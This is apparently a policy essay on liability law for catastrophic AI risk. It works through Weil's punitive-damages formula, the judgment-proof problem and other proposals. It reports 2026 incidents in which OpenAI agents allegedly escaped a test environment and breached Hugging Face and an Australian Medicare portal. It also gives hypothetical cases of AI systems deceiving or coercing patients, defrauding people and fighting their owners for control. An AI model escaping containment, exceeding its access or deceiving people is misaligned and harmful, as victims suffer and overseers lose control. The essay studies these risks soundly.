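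Weil also accepts that no incentive would prevent every mistake. A developer might release a model that looked safe on all the available evidence and find out too late that it wasn't. He thinks no policy short of a ban on building such systems could prevent this, and that it is too much to expect of liability. This is a reasonable reply to critics who expect perfection, but a weaker one to those who want slower releases, since a rule requiring more testing time might turn up new evidence.

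### Catastrophes that give no warning

Developers can learn from incidents only after they occur. Suppose each release of a new model carries the same probability p of a catastrophe, and developers have made n releases without one. The chance of this record is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians commonly rule out any value of p that would make the record less than 5% likely. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives a p of about 3/n, which is the largest risk per release that the record doesn't rule out.

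After 100 releases without a catastrophe, the risk could still be about 3% per release. After 1,000, it could be about 0.3%, which for a $200 billion catastrophe means up to $600 million of expected harm per release. Developers would need about three million such releases to lower the upper limit on the risk to one in a million. Counting every conversation as a trial could give them billions of trials, but these would be poor evidence about the first day that a model controls a bank's network, because most conversations resemble one another.

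A decade without a catastrophe would also do little to settle the argument between optimists and pessimists. Such a decade has a probability of about 99% if the yearly risk of catastrophe is 0.1%, and about 90% if it is 1%. An observer who began by considering the two figures equally likely should end the decade at about 52 to 48 in favour of the lower one. Damages for catastrophe would have been zero whichever figure was correct.

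Weil expects the kinds of failure that could cause a catastrophe to cause smaller harms too. He imagines an AI system running a clinical trial of a risky drug. It can't recruit enough patients honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part, and a few hundred of them fall ill and sue. The same flaw in the system might have led to something far worse, but here it has caused harm that a court can deal with. Weil would also raise the damages in such cases to reflect the worse outcome. Similarly, a system might defraud people online to gather resources for a larger plan before anyone shut it down.

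Weil thinks a few such cases would be enough, provided that one is likely to come before the catastrophe. If near misses are r times as common as catastrophes, and both occur at random, the chance that the catastrophe comes first is 1/(1 + r). This is about 5% if there are twenty near misses for every catastrophe, and 50% if there is only one.

Nobody knows what r is for frontier AI. Filan worried that a very capable system would either behave well or do something terrible and get away with it, which would make r small. Weil replied that a slightly different system would probably have had near misses, but he acknowledged that other policies will have to cover any dangers that come without near misses.

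He also raised the possibility that liability could lead developers to eliminate the failures that bring lawsuits while leaving the catastrophic risk as it was. For example, a developer might train its model out of petty fraud without changing whatever caused the fraud. Contrary to the scaling claim, it would then pay less in damages, and have fewer warnings, even though the danger was the same.

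### The agent incidents of 2026

A series of incidents in 2026 was the first real test of the claim for frontier AI. In July, agents running on OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 700 agents took part, according to two research organisations' reports cited by ABC News in *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face* (The Pulse of NH).

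Hugging Face seems to have lost fairly little, though it had to investigate the intrusion and clean up. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) reported that the agents reached some of the company's internal databases and service credentials. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, the only customer content they opened was five datasets that appeared to be linked to cybersecurity tests, and Hugging Face found no effect on its other public models and datasets. KQED reported that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion by itself, days before OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own testing.

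Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, responded by asking OpenAI for complete records of what the agents had done and $100 million worth of computing power. OpenAI had agreed to neither request when The Next Web published *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it* later that month. As of December 2026, Hugging Face does not appear to have sued or announced a settlement.

An outside nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, sued instead. On 29 September it asked a San Francisco court to bar OpenAI's agents from entering other people's systems without permission and to make the company change its development practices. The group alleges that it was harmed by having to divert staff and money to explaining the incident to regulators and the public. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit", The Pulse of NH reported.

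State officials had acted earlier. In a letter of 4 August, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and counterparts in other states accused OpenAI of failing to check that its test environment was actually isolated. The Alabama Attorney General (2026) followed with a subpoena on 24 August. California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the company's testing is a public nuisance and that it misled the public about its safeguards. He says OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has yet ruled on these allegations.

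OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Bonta said in September that his office was also examining Anthropic, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*, but his November suit names only OpenAI's companies. If other developers have the same problem, what each pays will depend partly on whom officials choose to pursue.

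California is seeking civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of the two OpenAI companies it names. If a judge counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation, the penalties would total $400,000 for the two companies together. Counting each of the roughly 17,600 recorded actions in the Hugging Face attack would bring the total to $88 million. The size of the penalty therefore depends far more on how the judge counts violations than on how much harm the agents did. California also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices it objects to and to change how it tests its models, and either could cost the company more than the penalties.

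None of this follows the simple sequence in which a victim sues and recovers its losses. Those losses would also be a poor measure of the danger. Suppose, with invented figures, that Hugging Face could have recovered $5 million, and that an escape like this one has a 1% chance of reaching a target where it would do $10 billion of damage. The expected harm is then about $105 million, 21 times what OpenAI would owe.

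The incentive can still be sound, because OpenAI would owe $10 billion in the unlucky case. Before the escape, its expected liability would therefore equal the expected harm, provided that it could pay. But a company, insurer or legislature that judged the danger by the damages so far would badly misjudge it and miss many of the incidents. California says OpenAI had publicly reported only 27 losses of control when the state sued, about a third of the 80 it had admitted to investigators. Victims can't sue over a breach they haven't heard of, though some of the 80 may have had no victims, since IBTimes UK points out that not all were successful attacks.

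The suits over chatbots fit Weil's account better. Axios counted a dozen lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to deaths, mental distress and other harm. The Associated Press reported that by November 2026 at least eight states were suing OpenAI over harm to children and adults. Severely injured people and their families have a strong reason to sue and know which product they blame. But the claims are still allegations, and the number of suits could reflect how many people use ChatGPT or how many lawyers are interested, as well as how dangerous the product is.

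OpenAI became more cautious after the Hugging Face attack. In August it announced more isolated test environments, tighter limits on internet access and more monitoring. In September its chief executive, Sam Altman, slowed the pace of development, and the company paused the release of its newest model. It did most of this before anyone had sued over the attack, and apparently before it had paid any damages. Fear of future lawsuits may have played a part, as Weil's emphasis on expectations would suggest, but so may fear of regulation or bad publicity. *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* (Forlini, 2026) reported that bad publicity was costing the company millions by early August. We can't separate these motives from this episode alone. If California's allegations are right, the extra caution was also not enough. The state alleges that another agent escaped during training on 20 September,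 and that the training run continued for two more hours even though OpenAI detected the escape within minutes.

Liability had even less effect in Australia. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent collecting public health data got into a portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance system, and opened private files containing general data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records. The company discovered the breach in August and told the government in September, through a low-level public email inbox. It later apologised and said it was "working to do better in the future", according to Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026).

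The Australian government at first planned to examine whether it could bring criminal charges (Associated Press, *OpenAI's Breach of Australian Health Department Website Prompts Rebuke From Prime Minister*, 2026). But the agent had broken no existing law, according to Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, and the police opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. OpenAI isn't expected to face any consequences. Any compensation would probably have been small, since Prime Minister Anthony Albanese described the breach as minor.

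His government nevertheless treated it as evidence of a much larger danger. It accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review, including mandatory safety standards, a new regulator that can impose heavy penalties, and a duty to report incidents by a deadline. It is also considering whether to criminalize failing to prevent an AI model from doing serious harm. OpenAI and Anthropic had told the Australian parliament that they currently decide for themselves whether to disclose such incidents and would welcome compulsory reporting, according to ČT24's *Austrálie zpřísní dohled nad umělou inteligencí, reaguje na incident spojený s OpenAI*. The government plans to put the new safety requirements before parliament in 2027.

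## Harms larger than the developer can pay for

A court can't collect more than a defendant owns. Economists call a defendant judgment-proof if it could do more harm than it could pay for, and Steven Shavell set out the consequences in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). Suppose a strictly liable developer has assets A and could cause a harm h that is larger than A. It loses only A if the accident happens, so it treats the harm as though it were that size. If it spends x on precautions and the probability of an accident is then p(x), it chooses x to minimise x + p(x)A, whereas the best choice for society minimises x + p(x)h. A rich company is judgment-proof only for enormous harms, but those are the AI harms that many people worry about most.

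### The $200 billion catastrophe with $5 billion in assets

The developer in Ramakrishnan's example could cause a $200 billion catastrophe but has only $5 billion in assets. It chose the comprehensive safety regime on the assumption that it could pay in full, so this shortfall changes its calculation under strict liability.

| Safety regime | Cost | Expected liability, capped at $5 billion | Developer's total | Society's total |
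|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $100 million | $100 million | $4 billion |
| Basic | $10 million | $50 million | $60 million | $2.01 billion |
| Advanced | $50 million | $25 million | $75 million | $1.05 billion |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | $5 million | $205 million | $0.4 billion |

The developer now picks the basic regime and leaves a 1% risk of catastrophe, ten times the risk society would want. If the catastrophe happens, the victims will share at most $5 billion, or 2.5 cents for each dollar they lost.

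A richer developer would choose a safer regime. Moving from no regime to the basic one costs $10 million and lowers the risk by one percentage point. This saves the developer an expected 1% of A, so it is worthwhile if A is more than $1 billion. The advanced regime costs another $40 million and saves a further 0.5% of A, so it is worthwhile if A is more than $8 billion. The comprehensive regime costs another $150 million and saves a further 0.4% of A, so it is worthwhile only if A is more than $37.5 billion.

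So in this example a company worth $40 billion takes the same precautions as one that could pay the whole $200 billion, partly because it has so few safety regimes to choose from. Suppose instead that it could spend any amount x on safety, and that the probability of catastrophe were $200,000 divided by x, which is still 0.1% at $200 million. A developer with assets A then has an expected cost of x + $200,000 × A/x, which is lowest when x is the square root of $200,000 × A. With assets of $200 billion it spends $200 million. With $37.5 billion it spends $87 million and leaves a risk of 0.23%, and with $5 billion it spends $32 million and leaves a risk of 0.63%. On this curve any shortfall in assets reduces spending on safety, though less than proportionally.

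The cap also distorts decisions about what to release. In an earlier example, a release would earn $300 million before safety costs, while precautions and expected harm would total $400 million. A strictly liable developer that could pay in full would cancel the release. A developer with $5 billion in assets would adopt the basic regime, expect to keep $240 million, and go ahead, leaving society about $1.7 billion worse off. In this case, the cap removes what was supposed to be strict liability's main advantage over negligence, its control over the activity level.

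Once the harm exceeds the developer's assets, the developer has no financial reason to make it smaller. Ramakrishnan imagines a company worth less than $1 trillion that can release a model in two ways. One carries a 1% risk of destroying $1 trillion of property, and the other carries a 1% risk of destroying $5 trillion but earns more. Under strict liability the company would lose everything in either disaster, so it takes the more profitable option. Weil agrees in *Your AI Breaks It?* that a company facing bankruptcy "has no further reason to care about additional increases in the potential harm".

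Limited assets can also encourage a developer to spend more on safety, because if an accident ruins it, the money it spent on precautions would otherwise have gone to the victims. At a 50% risk of ruin, a dollar of precaution costs the owners only about 50 cents on average, and in theory they could even spend too much. At a 1% risk it costs them 99 cents, so the effect hardly matters for rare catastrophes. It also applies only to precautions that make an accident less likely, rather than less severe.

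### Whether today's developers could pay

Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, asked which AI companies could survive a sudden $20 billion bill. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, chose that figure because it is about the most that commercial insurers could cover for one firm. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could pay easily, since each has net assets and yearly revenue in the hundreds of billions. Smaller startups such as Mistral and Cohere would probably go bankrupt. In mid-2025, OpenAI and Anthropic were losing money and probably didn't have enough cash, but their investors might have supplied it.

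Both have since grown so much that neither now looks judgment-proof against a $20 billion claim. Investors valued OpenAI at $300 billion in March 2025 and $852 billion a year later, and Reuters reported in *OpenAI targets $30 billion funding at $1.4 trillion valuation* (2026) that it was seeking a still higher valuation. Anthropic's annualised revenue was about $2 billion in Trout's figures and had passed $65 billion by the end of July 2026, according to a source quoted in Reuters' *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion* (2026).

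However, a company's valuation overstates what victims could collect, because it reflects profits that investors expect in ordinary times, most of which a disaster could destroy. Much of an AI startup's value lies in its algorithms, its brand and what its staff know. Creditors can't seize what staff know, and California law lets employees leave for a competitor. More than 700 OpenAI employees threatened to do roughly that in November 2023, when the board removed Sam Altman. Computer chips are easier to sell, but they may not be worth enough to cover the harm. Trout estimated that the 200,000 chips in Colossus, the supercomputer of Elon Musk's company xAI, were worth roughly $4 billion, and wasn't sure that xAI owned them.

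Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company worth $850 billion causes $200 billion of harm and loses 90% of its value as customers and staff leave. It is now worth $85 billion. Lenders whose loans are secured on its data centres take $25 billion of that, because they are paid before injured people in bankruptcy. The victims share the remaining $60 billion, which covers 30% of the harm.

But the owners have lost the whole $850 billion, and that is the loss they should have weighed before the disaster. In a model by the economists Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric, which Trout summarises, a company's owners stand to lose its future profits as well as its present assets. If an accident is the most likely cause of the company's failure, they may take even more care than society would want. A developer that can't compensate its victims can therefore still have a strong reason not to injure them.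 Only part of that reason comes from the law, though. If the customers and staff would have left even without the lawsuits, liability cost the owners only the last $85 billion.

Trout concludes that judgment-proofness isn't the main problem for the largest developers, and says this surprised him. He had argued the opposite in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024), where he wrote that the risk of an AI catastrophe "creates an extreme judgment-proof problem". He changed his mind partly because of a thought experiment. He doubts that Altman or Musk would act much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash for accidents.

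The two conclusions conflict less than they seem to, because they are about harms of different sizes. Trout's later test stops at $20 billion because commercial insurance does, but a catastrophe could cost more than that. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, and notes that someone might use AI to spread a worse virus. OpenAI's valuation of $852 billion would cover about 5% of that $16 trillion. On the square-root curve above, a developer with $852 billion to lose would spend $413 million on safety and leave a risk of 0.048%. For a harm of $16 trillion, society would want the developer to spend about $1.8 billion and reduce the risk to 0.011%.

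A large enough catastrophe could make it impossible to sue the developer, whatever its assets. As Weil notes, nobody could sue over human extinction, and a lesser catastrophe might leave no working courts. Liability for the catastrophe itself would then add nothing to the developer's other reasons for avoiding it.

### Small companies and sheltered parents

A rich company can make itself judgment-proof by putting dangerous work in a poor subsidiary, because a parent company generally doesn't owe its subsidiary's debts. Suppose the developer gives a subsidiary $900 million in assets and has it run the risky model. With no safety regime, the subsidiary's expected cost is 2% of $900 million, or $18 million. The basic regime would raise that to $19 million, so the subsidiary takes no precautions.

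A frontier developer would probably find it harder to shield itself from liability through a subsidiary than a chemical company with a separate plant in another state would. The parent company's own engineers will usually have trained the model, so victims could sue the parent for carelessness in training. Still, there is good evidence that companies change their behavior when they have this kind of protection.

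Pat Akey and Ian Appel (2021), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, studied the effects of *United States v. Bestfoods*, a 1998 Supreme Court decision that limited when a parent company must pay to clean up its subsidiary's pollution. Courts in some parts of the country had previously held parents responsible more readily than others, so the decision gave some parents much more new protection. After the decision, toxic emissions from those parents' subsidiaries rose by 5% to 9% relative to other subsidiaries' emissions. The subsidiaries had invested less in equipment to control pollution, and they don't seem to have been producing more.

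Judson Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, studied a change in the opposite direction. Oil and gas wells can leak into groundwater, and a small producer can go bankrupt and leave the state to plug its wells. In the early 2000s Texas began requiring producers to post a bond of $25,000 to $250,000, depending on how many wells they had, which the state could use if they failed to clean up. Using state records, Boomhower found that small producers then did substantially less environmental damage and also produced less. Most of the production they gave up moved to larger companies with better environmental records. Trout cites the study as evidence that bankruptcy protection makes companies less careful and that compulsory insurance can restore some of that care.

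These findings are hard to explain unless companies take less care when someone else will bear the loss, but we can't tell from them how large the effect would be for AI. The Texas effect was concentrated among small firms, while the most capable models come from very large ones. Both studies also deal with pollution that happens regularly, so companies had some idea what it would cost them. A developer that has never had a catastrophe may not calculate the cost of one nearly as closely.

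### Expecting a rescue

A company may also expect the government to pay. No government can credibly promise that it would let a vital industry collapse, or leave the victims without help, after a large enough disaster. Trout thinks this is increasingly relevant to AI, because American administrations of both parties have come to see the industry as critical to the economy and national security.

Suppose a developer has $40 billion and expects a 50% chance that a taxpayer-funded rescue would leave its owners no worse off. It then acts as if it had $20 billion at stake. In the three-regime example, it drops from the comprehensive regime to the advanced one, which raises the chance of catastrophe from 0.1% to 0.5%. The developer's expectation would have this effect even if the rescue never came.

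Help for the victims doesn't have the same effect unless it reduces what the developer owes. After the *Deepwater Horizon* oil spill of 2010, the government provided emergency services and funds, but Trout's brief look at the case suggests that the government gave the companies responsible little for free. The public might also want to punish AI companies after a disaster, as it turned against nuclear power after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. Ramakrishnan adds that even if a company can expect a bailout, its executives will generally be much worse off financially if it becomes insolvent, and they may also lose status and influence. This gives executives a personal reason to be careful, though a weaker one if they plan to leave before any insolvency.

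### Whether negligence works better near insolvency

Ramakrishnan uses the judgment-proof problem to argue for negligence. Under strict liability, a company that causes more harm than it can pay for is ruined however careful it was. Under negligence, it can survive by persuading a jury that it took reasonable care, so it still has a reason to take precautions when the possible harm is far beyond its means.

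Suppose his company, choosing between a release that risks $1 trillion of damage and one that risks $5 trillion, has $900 billion. Each release has a 1% chance of ending in disaster, so the company's expected loss is $9 billion either way if a jury is sure to find against it. Under negligence, choosing the safer release might raise its chance of winning the case by ten percentage points, which would be worth $900 million to it. Under strict liability, that choice would be worth nothing to it.

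He also expects a negligence rule to give the general counsel more influence inside the company, because the counsel could tell the board that more testing might save the company from bankruptcy. That advice would be false under strict liability, so decisions would fall more to business managers and programmers, who may be less sensitive to the danger.

The argument is sound, but his three-regime example shows its limits. He says that negligence gives the developer with $5 billion a significant incentive to adopt the advanced and comprehensive regimes. If the court requires the advanced regime, the developer can comply for $50 million and owe nothing, or stay with the basic regime at an expected total cost of $60 million. It therefore complies, which it wouldn't have done under strict liability. But if the court requires the comprehensive regime, complying costs $200 million, so the developer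 stays with the basic one. Its expected liability under the basic regime is only $50 million, and no liability rule can make it worth spending another $190 million to avoid that.

Negligence lowers the assets a developer needs before it will adopt a safer regime. If the court requires the advanced regime, the developer needs $4 billion to adopt it, compared with $8 billion under strict liability. If the court requires the comprehensive regime, it needs $30 billion, compared with $37.5 billion. These gains are useful but not large when the harm is $200 billion. They also depend on the court choosing the right standard, and if the developer meets that standard and disaster strikes anyway, the victims don't get even the $5 billion. Ramakrishnan considers the problem severe under either rule, because trials are expensive and juries make mistakes.

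Weil accepts the limit too, but wants to keep strict liability and have courts award punitive damages for near misses, when the developer can still afford to pay. Other proposals would spread the cost beyond one company. One, described on Oxford Law Blogs, would make frontier companies jointly liable for whatever one of them can't pay. Trout (2024) wanted the government to sell them compulsory insurance at a price based on risk. Reti and Weil (2026), in *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable*, suggest catastrophe bonds, whose investors would lose their money if the disaster happened.

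### Racing faster when ruin is near

Ramakrishnan warns that liability could also make a developer more reckless after it has caused terrible harm and is awaiting trial. Because the company will probably lose everything if it carries on as before, it may prefer a long shot that could earn enough to pay the judgment. Economists call this gambling for resurrection.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a company worth $5 billion expects to owe victims $20 billion in three years. If it operates safely, the victims will get the whole $5 billion and the shareholders will get nothing. If it rushes out a new model instead, it has a 10% chance of being worth $50 billion and a 90% chance of being worthless. The company's expected value is still $5 billion. But the shareholders now have a 10% chance of keeping $30 billion after paying the victims, which is worth $3 billion to them, while the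 victims' expected payment falls from $5 billion to $2 billion. If the rushed release also has a 5% chance of doing $100 billion of new harm, it adds $5 billion to other people's expected losses, which the shareholders can largely ignore because the company will probably go bankrupt anyway.

A negligence rule reduces this temptation a little, because the company has some hope of winning the case and a jury that hears about its recent recklessness may be less inclined to believe it was careful before. But Ramakrishnan thinks any exposure to ruinous liability will create some of this temptation. A court or creditor could also restrain the company before the trial, although with AI it would have to act quickly.

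A company can reach the same position without an accident, by running out of money. In Evans and Gilpatric's model, a company threatened mainly by low profits takes even less care than an ordinary judgment-proof firm, because spending on safety makes commercial failure more likely. Trout cites studies in which companies in financial difficulty had less safe products or more workplace injuries, though this could have several causes.

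AI companies may feel this pressure even when they are rich, because many of their leaders think that the first to build a much more capable system will win almost everything. Suppose a company worth $100 billion could test a model for three more months and cut the chance of a $200 billion catastrophe from 1% to 0.5%. That would save society $1 billion on average, but the company only $500 million, since its owners can't lose more than $100 billion. The company also believes that the delay would add a 5% chance of losing its whole business to a rival, an expected cost of $5 billion. Most of that $5 billion would not be a loss to society, because customers would buy from the rival instead. So the company releases the model now, and it would do so even if it could pay for the entire catastrophe, because $1 billion is still much less than $5 billion.

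## Punitive damages for catastrophes that did not happen

A developer that could never pay for a catastrophe may still be able to pay for a smaller accident with the same cause. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil (2024) proposes that courts respond to the smaller accident by awarding the victims ordinary compensation and adding punitive damages for the catastrophe that the developer had risked. The Oregon Law Review is due to publish the paper under a new title, *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*.

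Suppose a release carries a 1 in 100,000 chance of a catastrophe that would do $10 trillion of harm, an expected loss of $100 million. It also has a 10% chance of a related accident that would do $50 million of harm, which the developer could easily pay. If a court adds $1 billion in punitive damages whenever that accident happens, the developer expects to pay 10% of $1 billion, or $100 million, and so bears the expected cost of the catastrophe in advance. It also expects to pay $5 million in compensation for the accident. A release that would earn $60 million looks profitable if the developer owes only compensation, but not if it also owes punitive damages.

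The proposal needs a line between harms that compensation can cover and harms that it can't. Weil told AXRP that his paper drew the line at $1 trillion, but that existing insurance policies tend to stop at about $10 billion. He would start with a low figure and raise it for any developer that could show it had more coverage. If a court instead kept the line at $1 trillion for a developer that could pay only $100 billion, the punitive damages would not account for the risk of a $500 billion disaster, and the developer could pay only a fifth of the compensation if the disaster happened.

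### The formula

Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* (2024) gives a formula for the punitive damages S that one plaintiff should receive:

S = N × (CP ÷ CT) × (EP ÷ EA)

N is the expected harm from catastrophes too large to pay for, judged as of when the developer trained or released the system. CP is the plaintiff's compensatory damages. CT is the total payable harm expected from the developer's conduct. EP and EA adjust for how closely the accident is related to the catastrophe, and cancel out if there is only one kind of accident.

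In the example, N is $100 million. CP is $50 million if we treat the victims as a single plaintiff, and CT is 10% of that, or $5 million. The formula gives $100 million × 10, which is the $1 billion we started with.

Weil defines CT as expected harm, but later in the same post he describes estimating it from the harm the system has actually done. A court that divided by the actual $50 million would award only $100 million. Since the accident has a 10% chance of happening, the developer would expect to pay $10 million, a tenth of the risk it created.

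His best-known example has the same problem. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil imagines that the deceitful AI system running a clinical trial injures 100 patients, who lose $100,000 each. A jury finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, an expected loss of $2 billion, so each patient receives $20 million in punitive damages. This total is right only if the trial was certain to go wrong. If it had a 10% chance of going wrong, the developer's expected payment would have been only $200 million, and the total award should have been $20 billion. Only the definition based on expected harm achieves what Weil wants.

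EP and EA are elasticities that measure how much the catastrophic risk falls when precautions reduce a particular kind of smaller harm. EP is 1 if precautions that halve the plaintiff's expected harm also halve the catastrophic risk, and 0.2 if they reduce that risk by only 10%. EA is the average for all the payable harms the system might cause.

Suppose a hospital's AI system might deceive patients to get them into a drug trial, or might misread labels and give patients the wrong dose. Each failure has a 5% chance of happening and would do $50 million of harm. The elasticity is 1 for deception and 0.2 for misread labels, so the average is 0.6. If N is still $100 million, the formula gives punitive damages of about $1.67 billion for the deception and $333 million for the wrong doses. The developer still expects to pay $100 million in punitive damages, but five-sixths of that now comes from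 the risk of deception, so the developer has the most reason to reduce that risk.

### Two related rules

In *Punitive Damages: An Economic Analysis* (1998), A. Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell argued that courts should raise damages to offset an injurer's chance of escaping liability. If the probability of being held liable is q, total damages should equal the harm divided by q. In an earlier example, an AI agent misdirected payments and cost 200 suppliers $50,000 each, but only half made a claim. Under Polinsky and Shavell's rule, each of those 100 would receive $100,000, so the developer would pay $10 million, the full amount of the harm.

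Weil reaches $1 billion by the same method, dividing $100 million by 10%. But Polinsky and Shavell's multiplier accounts for harm to real people who never collected damages, while Weil's accounts for harm that nobody suffered. Courts haven't adopted even the older rule. Weil told AXRP that he doesn't expect them to follow his advice either, since Polinsky and Shavell are "much more prestigious people than I am". He suspects that many lawyers see punitive damages mainly as a way for society to express disapproval, a purpose that doesn't fit cases where the company was careful.

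The economist Robin Hanson proposed a more mechanical rule. "Foom" is slang for an AI system improving itself so quickly that people lose control of it, and Overcoming Bias' *Foom Liability* sets out Hanson's formula for the damages D that a strictly liable company should pay:

D = (M + H) × Fᵏ

H is the harm to the victims, M is a fixed sum, F is a multiplier greater than 1, and k is how many of eight warning conditions contributed to the harm. Seven of the conditions are that the AI system was improving itself, acting as an agent, handling a wide range of tasks, intentionally deceiving people, greatly changing its values, fighting its owners for control of itself, and stealing other people's property. The eighth is that its owners were negligent in monitoring it.

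Hanson leaves the values of M and F open. If M is $10 million and F is 2, a $50 million accident that meets four conditions costs the developer $960 million, close to the $1.05 billion total in the first example. A fifth condition doubles that to $1.92 billion, however much or little it raises the risk of catastrophe. The two formulas differ more for trivial harms. The agent that allegedly hacked into a sold-out fitness class cost the person who lost a place perhaps $20. If the incident met two of Hanson's conditions, the developer would owe about $40 million. Weil's formula, at the 20 to 1 ratio in the first example, would add only $400.

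Hanson wanted to limit the discretion of judges and juries. Weil replied on AXRP that many of the conditions aren't simply true or false, so a court would still have to decide what to do with a system that was "sorta kinda self-improving". He also sees no good reason to weight all eight equally. He would welcome a formula whose inputs juries could estimate more easily than those in his own, but he doesn't think anybody knows enough yet to write one.

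### Whether the awards would change a developer's choices

The developer in Ramakrishnan's example had $5 billion in assets and could cause a $200 billion catastrophe. It chose the basic safety regime because it could lose no more than its assets. Suppose that related accidents are 20 times as common as catastrophes and that each safety regime reduces both by the same proportion. Weil's formula then gives punitive damages of $200 billion ÷ 20, or $10 billion per accident. The developer can pay only half of that, but its risk of losing everything is 21 times as high as before.

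The table shows the developer's expected total cost, including precautions and whatever it could pay after a catastrophe. It leaves out compensation for the smaller accidents.

| Safety regime | No punitive damages | One related accident per catastrophe | Twenty related accidents per catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $100 million | $200 million | $2.1 billion |
| Basic | $60 million | $110 million | $1.06 billion |
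| Advanced | $75 million | $100 million | $575 million |
| Comprehensive | $205 million | $210 million | $305 million |

If there are 20 smaller accidents per catastrophe, the developer chooses the comprehensive regime, which is also the best one for society. If there is only one, it chooses the advanced regime, which leaves five times as much risk. The developer switches to the comprehensive regime at about seven accidents per catastrophe. So the proposal can do a lot of good even when courts can't collect the full award, as long as smaller accidents are common enough.

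When the smaller accidents are rare, the awards become too large to collect. In the first example, the award was $1 billion because the smaller accident had a 10% chance of happening. If the chance were 0.2%, the award would have to be $50 billion, and if it were 0.02%, $500 billion. In that last case, a developer with $50 billion would expect to pay only $10 million for a risk worth $100 million. Weil grants that a sufficiently risky system could make the punitive award, too, larger than anyone could pay.

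### Accidents that never happen, or that developers prevent too cheaply

A catastrophe with no smaller accident before it would produce no punitive damages. Weil concedes this in *The limits of liability* (2024) and says developers would then have too little incentive to reduce the risk. He sees no strong reason to think smaller accidents will be rare, but this is a judgment rather than a finding.

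The more than 80 losses of control that California alleges at OpenAI are some evidence for his view, at least for current systems. But under Weil's proposal, a court could act on a loss of control only if it injured someone who then sued. One that hurt nobody would bring no punitive damages, even if it nearly caused a disaster.

One of Weil's examples shows how developers might prevent only the small accidents. Before release, a laboratory finds signs that its model may be misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims its makers did not intend. The laboratory could cheaply train away the behavior it noticed, but Weil thinks this would almost certainly leave the underlying problem in place. It could instead retrain the model from an earlier stage, or wait for better tools for understanding what the model has learned. Weil hopes liability will give the more cautious people in the laboratory a financial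 argument for the expensive options.

Suppose the cheap fix costs $1 million and lowers the chance of the smaller accident from 10% to 1% without affecting the chance of catastrophe. Retraining costs $40 million and halves both risks. A jury that applies Weil's formula correctly will raise the award from $1 billion to $10 billion after the cheap fix, because N is still $100 million and the accident is ten times rarer. If the developer can pay that much, its expected punitive damages remain $100 million. Retraining cuts them to $50 million, a saving that exceeds its $40 million cost.

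If the jury still awards $1 billion per accident, the cheap fix lowers the expected punitive damages from $100 million to $10 million. Retraining would then save only about another $5 million, so the developer won't do it.

Weil's formula therefore deals with suppression in principle, as long as some risk of a smaller accident remains. In practice, a jury would have to punish a developer ten times as harshly because the developer made accidents ten times rarer. The developer's lawyers will present the lower accident rate as proof of care, and many jurors will probably agree. The elasticities don't solve this, because they only divide the total among different accidents. To set the total, the jury still needs to know how unlikely the accident was and how large a catastrophe the developer risked.

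### Asking a jury for a disputed probability

Jurors would have to estimate the chance of something that has never happened, which is harder than putting a value on the pain of an injured person in front of them. *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* suggests breaking the question into parts. For each way the system might cause a catastrophe, one set of tests would estimate the probability that it was capable of doing so, and another would estimate the probability that it would do so if it were capable. Multiplying these two probabilities by the size of the harm gives the expected loss. The sum of these losses is a lower bound for N, since the testers may have missed some of the ways the system could cause a catastrophe.

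Suppose the developer's expert says there was a 2% chance that the model could have caused a $10 trillion catastrophe, and a 0.005% chance that it would have done so if it could. N is then $10 million. The plaintiffs' expert accepts the 2% but puts the second figure at 0.5%, which raises N to $1 billion. With a 10% chance of the smaller accident, the right award is $100 million on the first estimate and $10 billion on the second, and both estimates would be hard to refute.

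Weil's main reply is that any policy for reducing AI risk depends, at least implicitly, on an estimate of this kind. A regulator who requires a $30 million precaution is assuming that it prevents at least $30 million of expected harm. He also thinks a jury is better placed than a regulator to make the estimate, because it hears the case after the system has failed and can learn from the failure.

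This has to fit with his rule that jurors should judge N as of the time of the training or release, not as though the developer had known the accident was coming. On AXRP he reconciled the two by saying that a failure may be evidence of what the developer knew or should have known. For example, the jury could consider that the system had deceived its testers in a similar way a month earlier. If the deception was new, the accident should count for much less. Jurors may find this distinction hard to apply with injured patients in the courtroom.

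He also argues that juries needn't be accurate in each case. A developer deciding whether to release a model cares about the average award it might face, so errors in both directions would tend to cancel out. This argument holds only if the developer can pay the largest awards. If half of juries award $100 million and half award $10 billion, the average is $5.05 billion. A developer with $4 billion expects to pay only $2.05 billion on average, because bankruptcy caps its loss at $4 billion.

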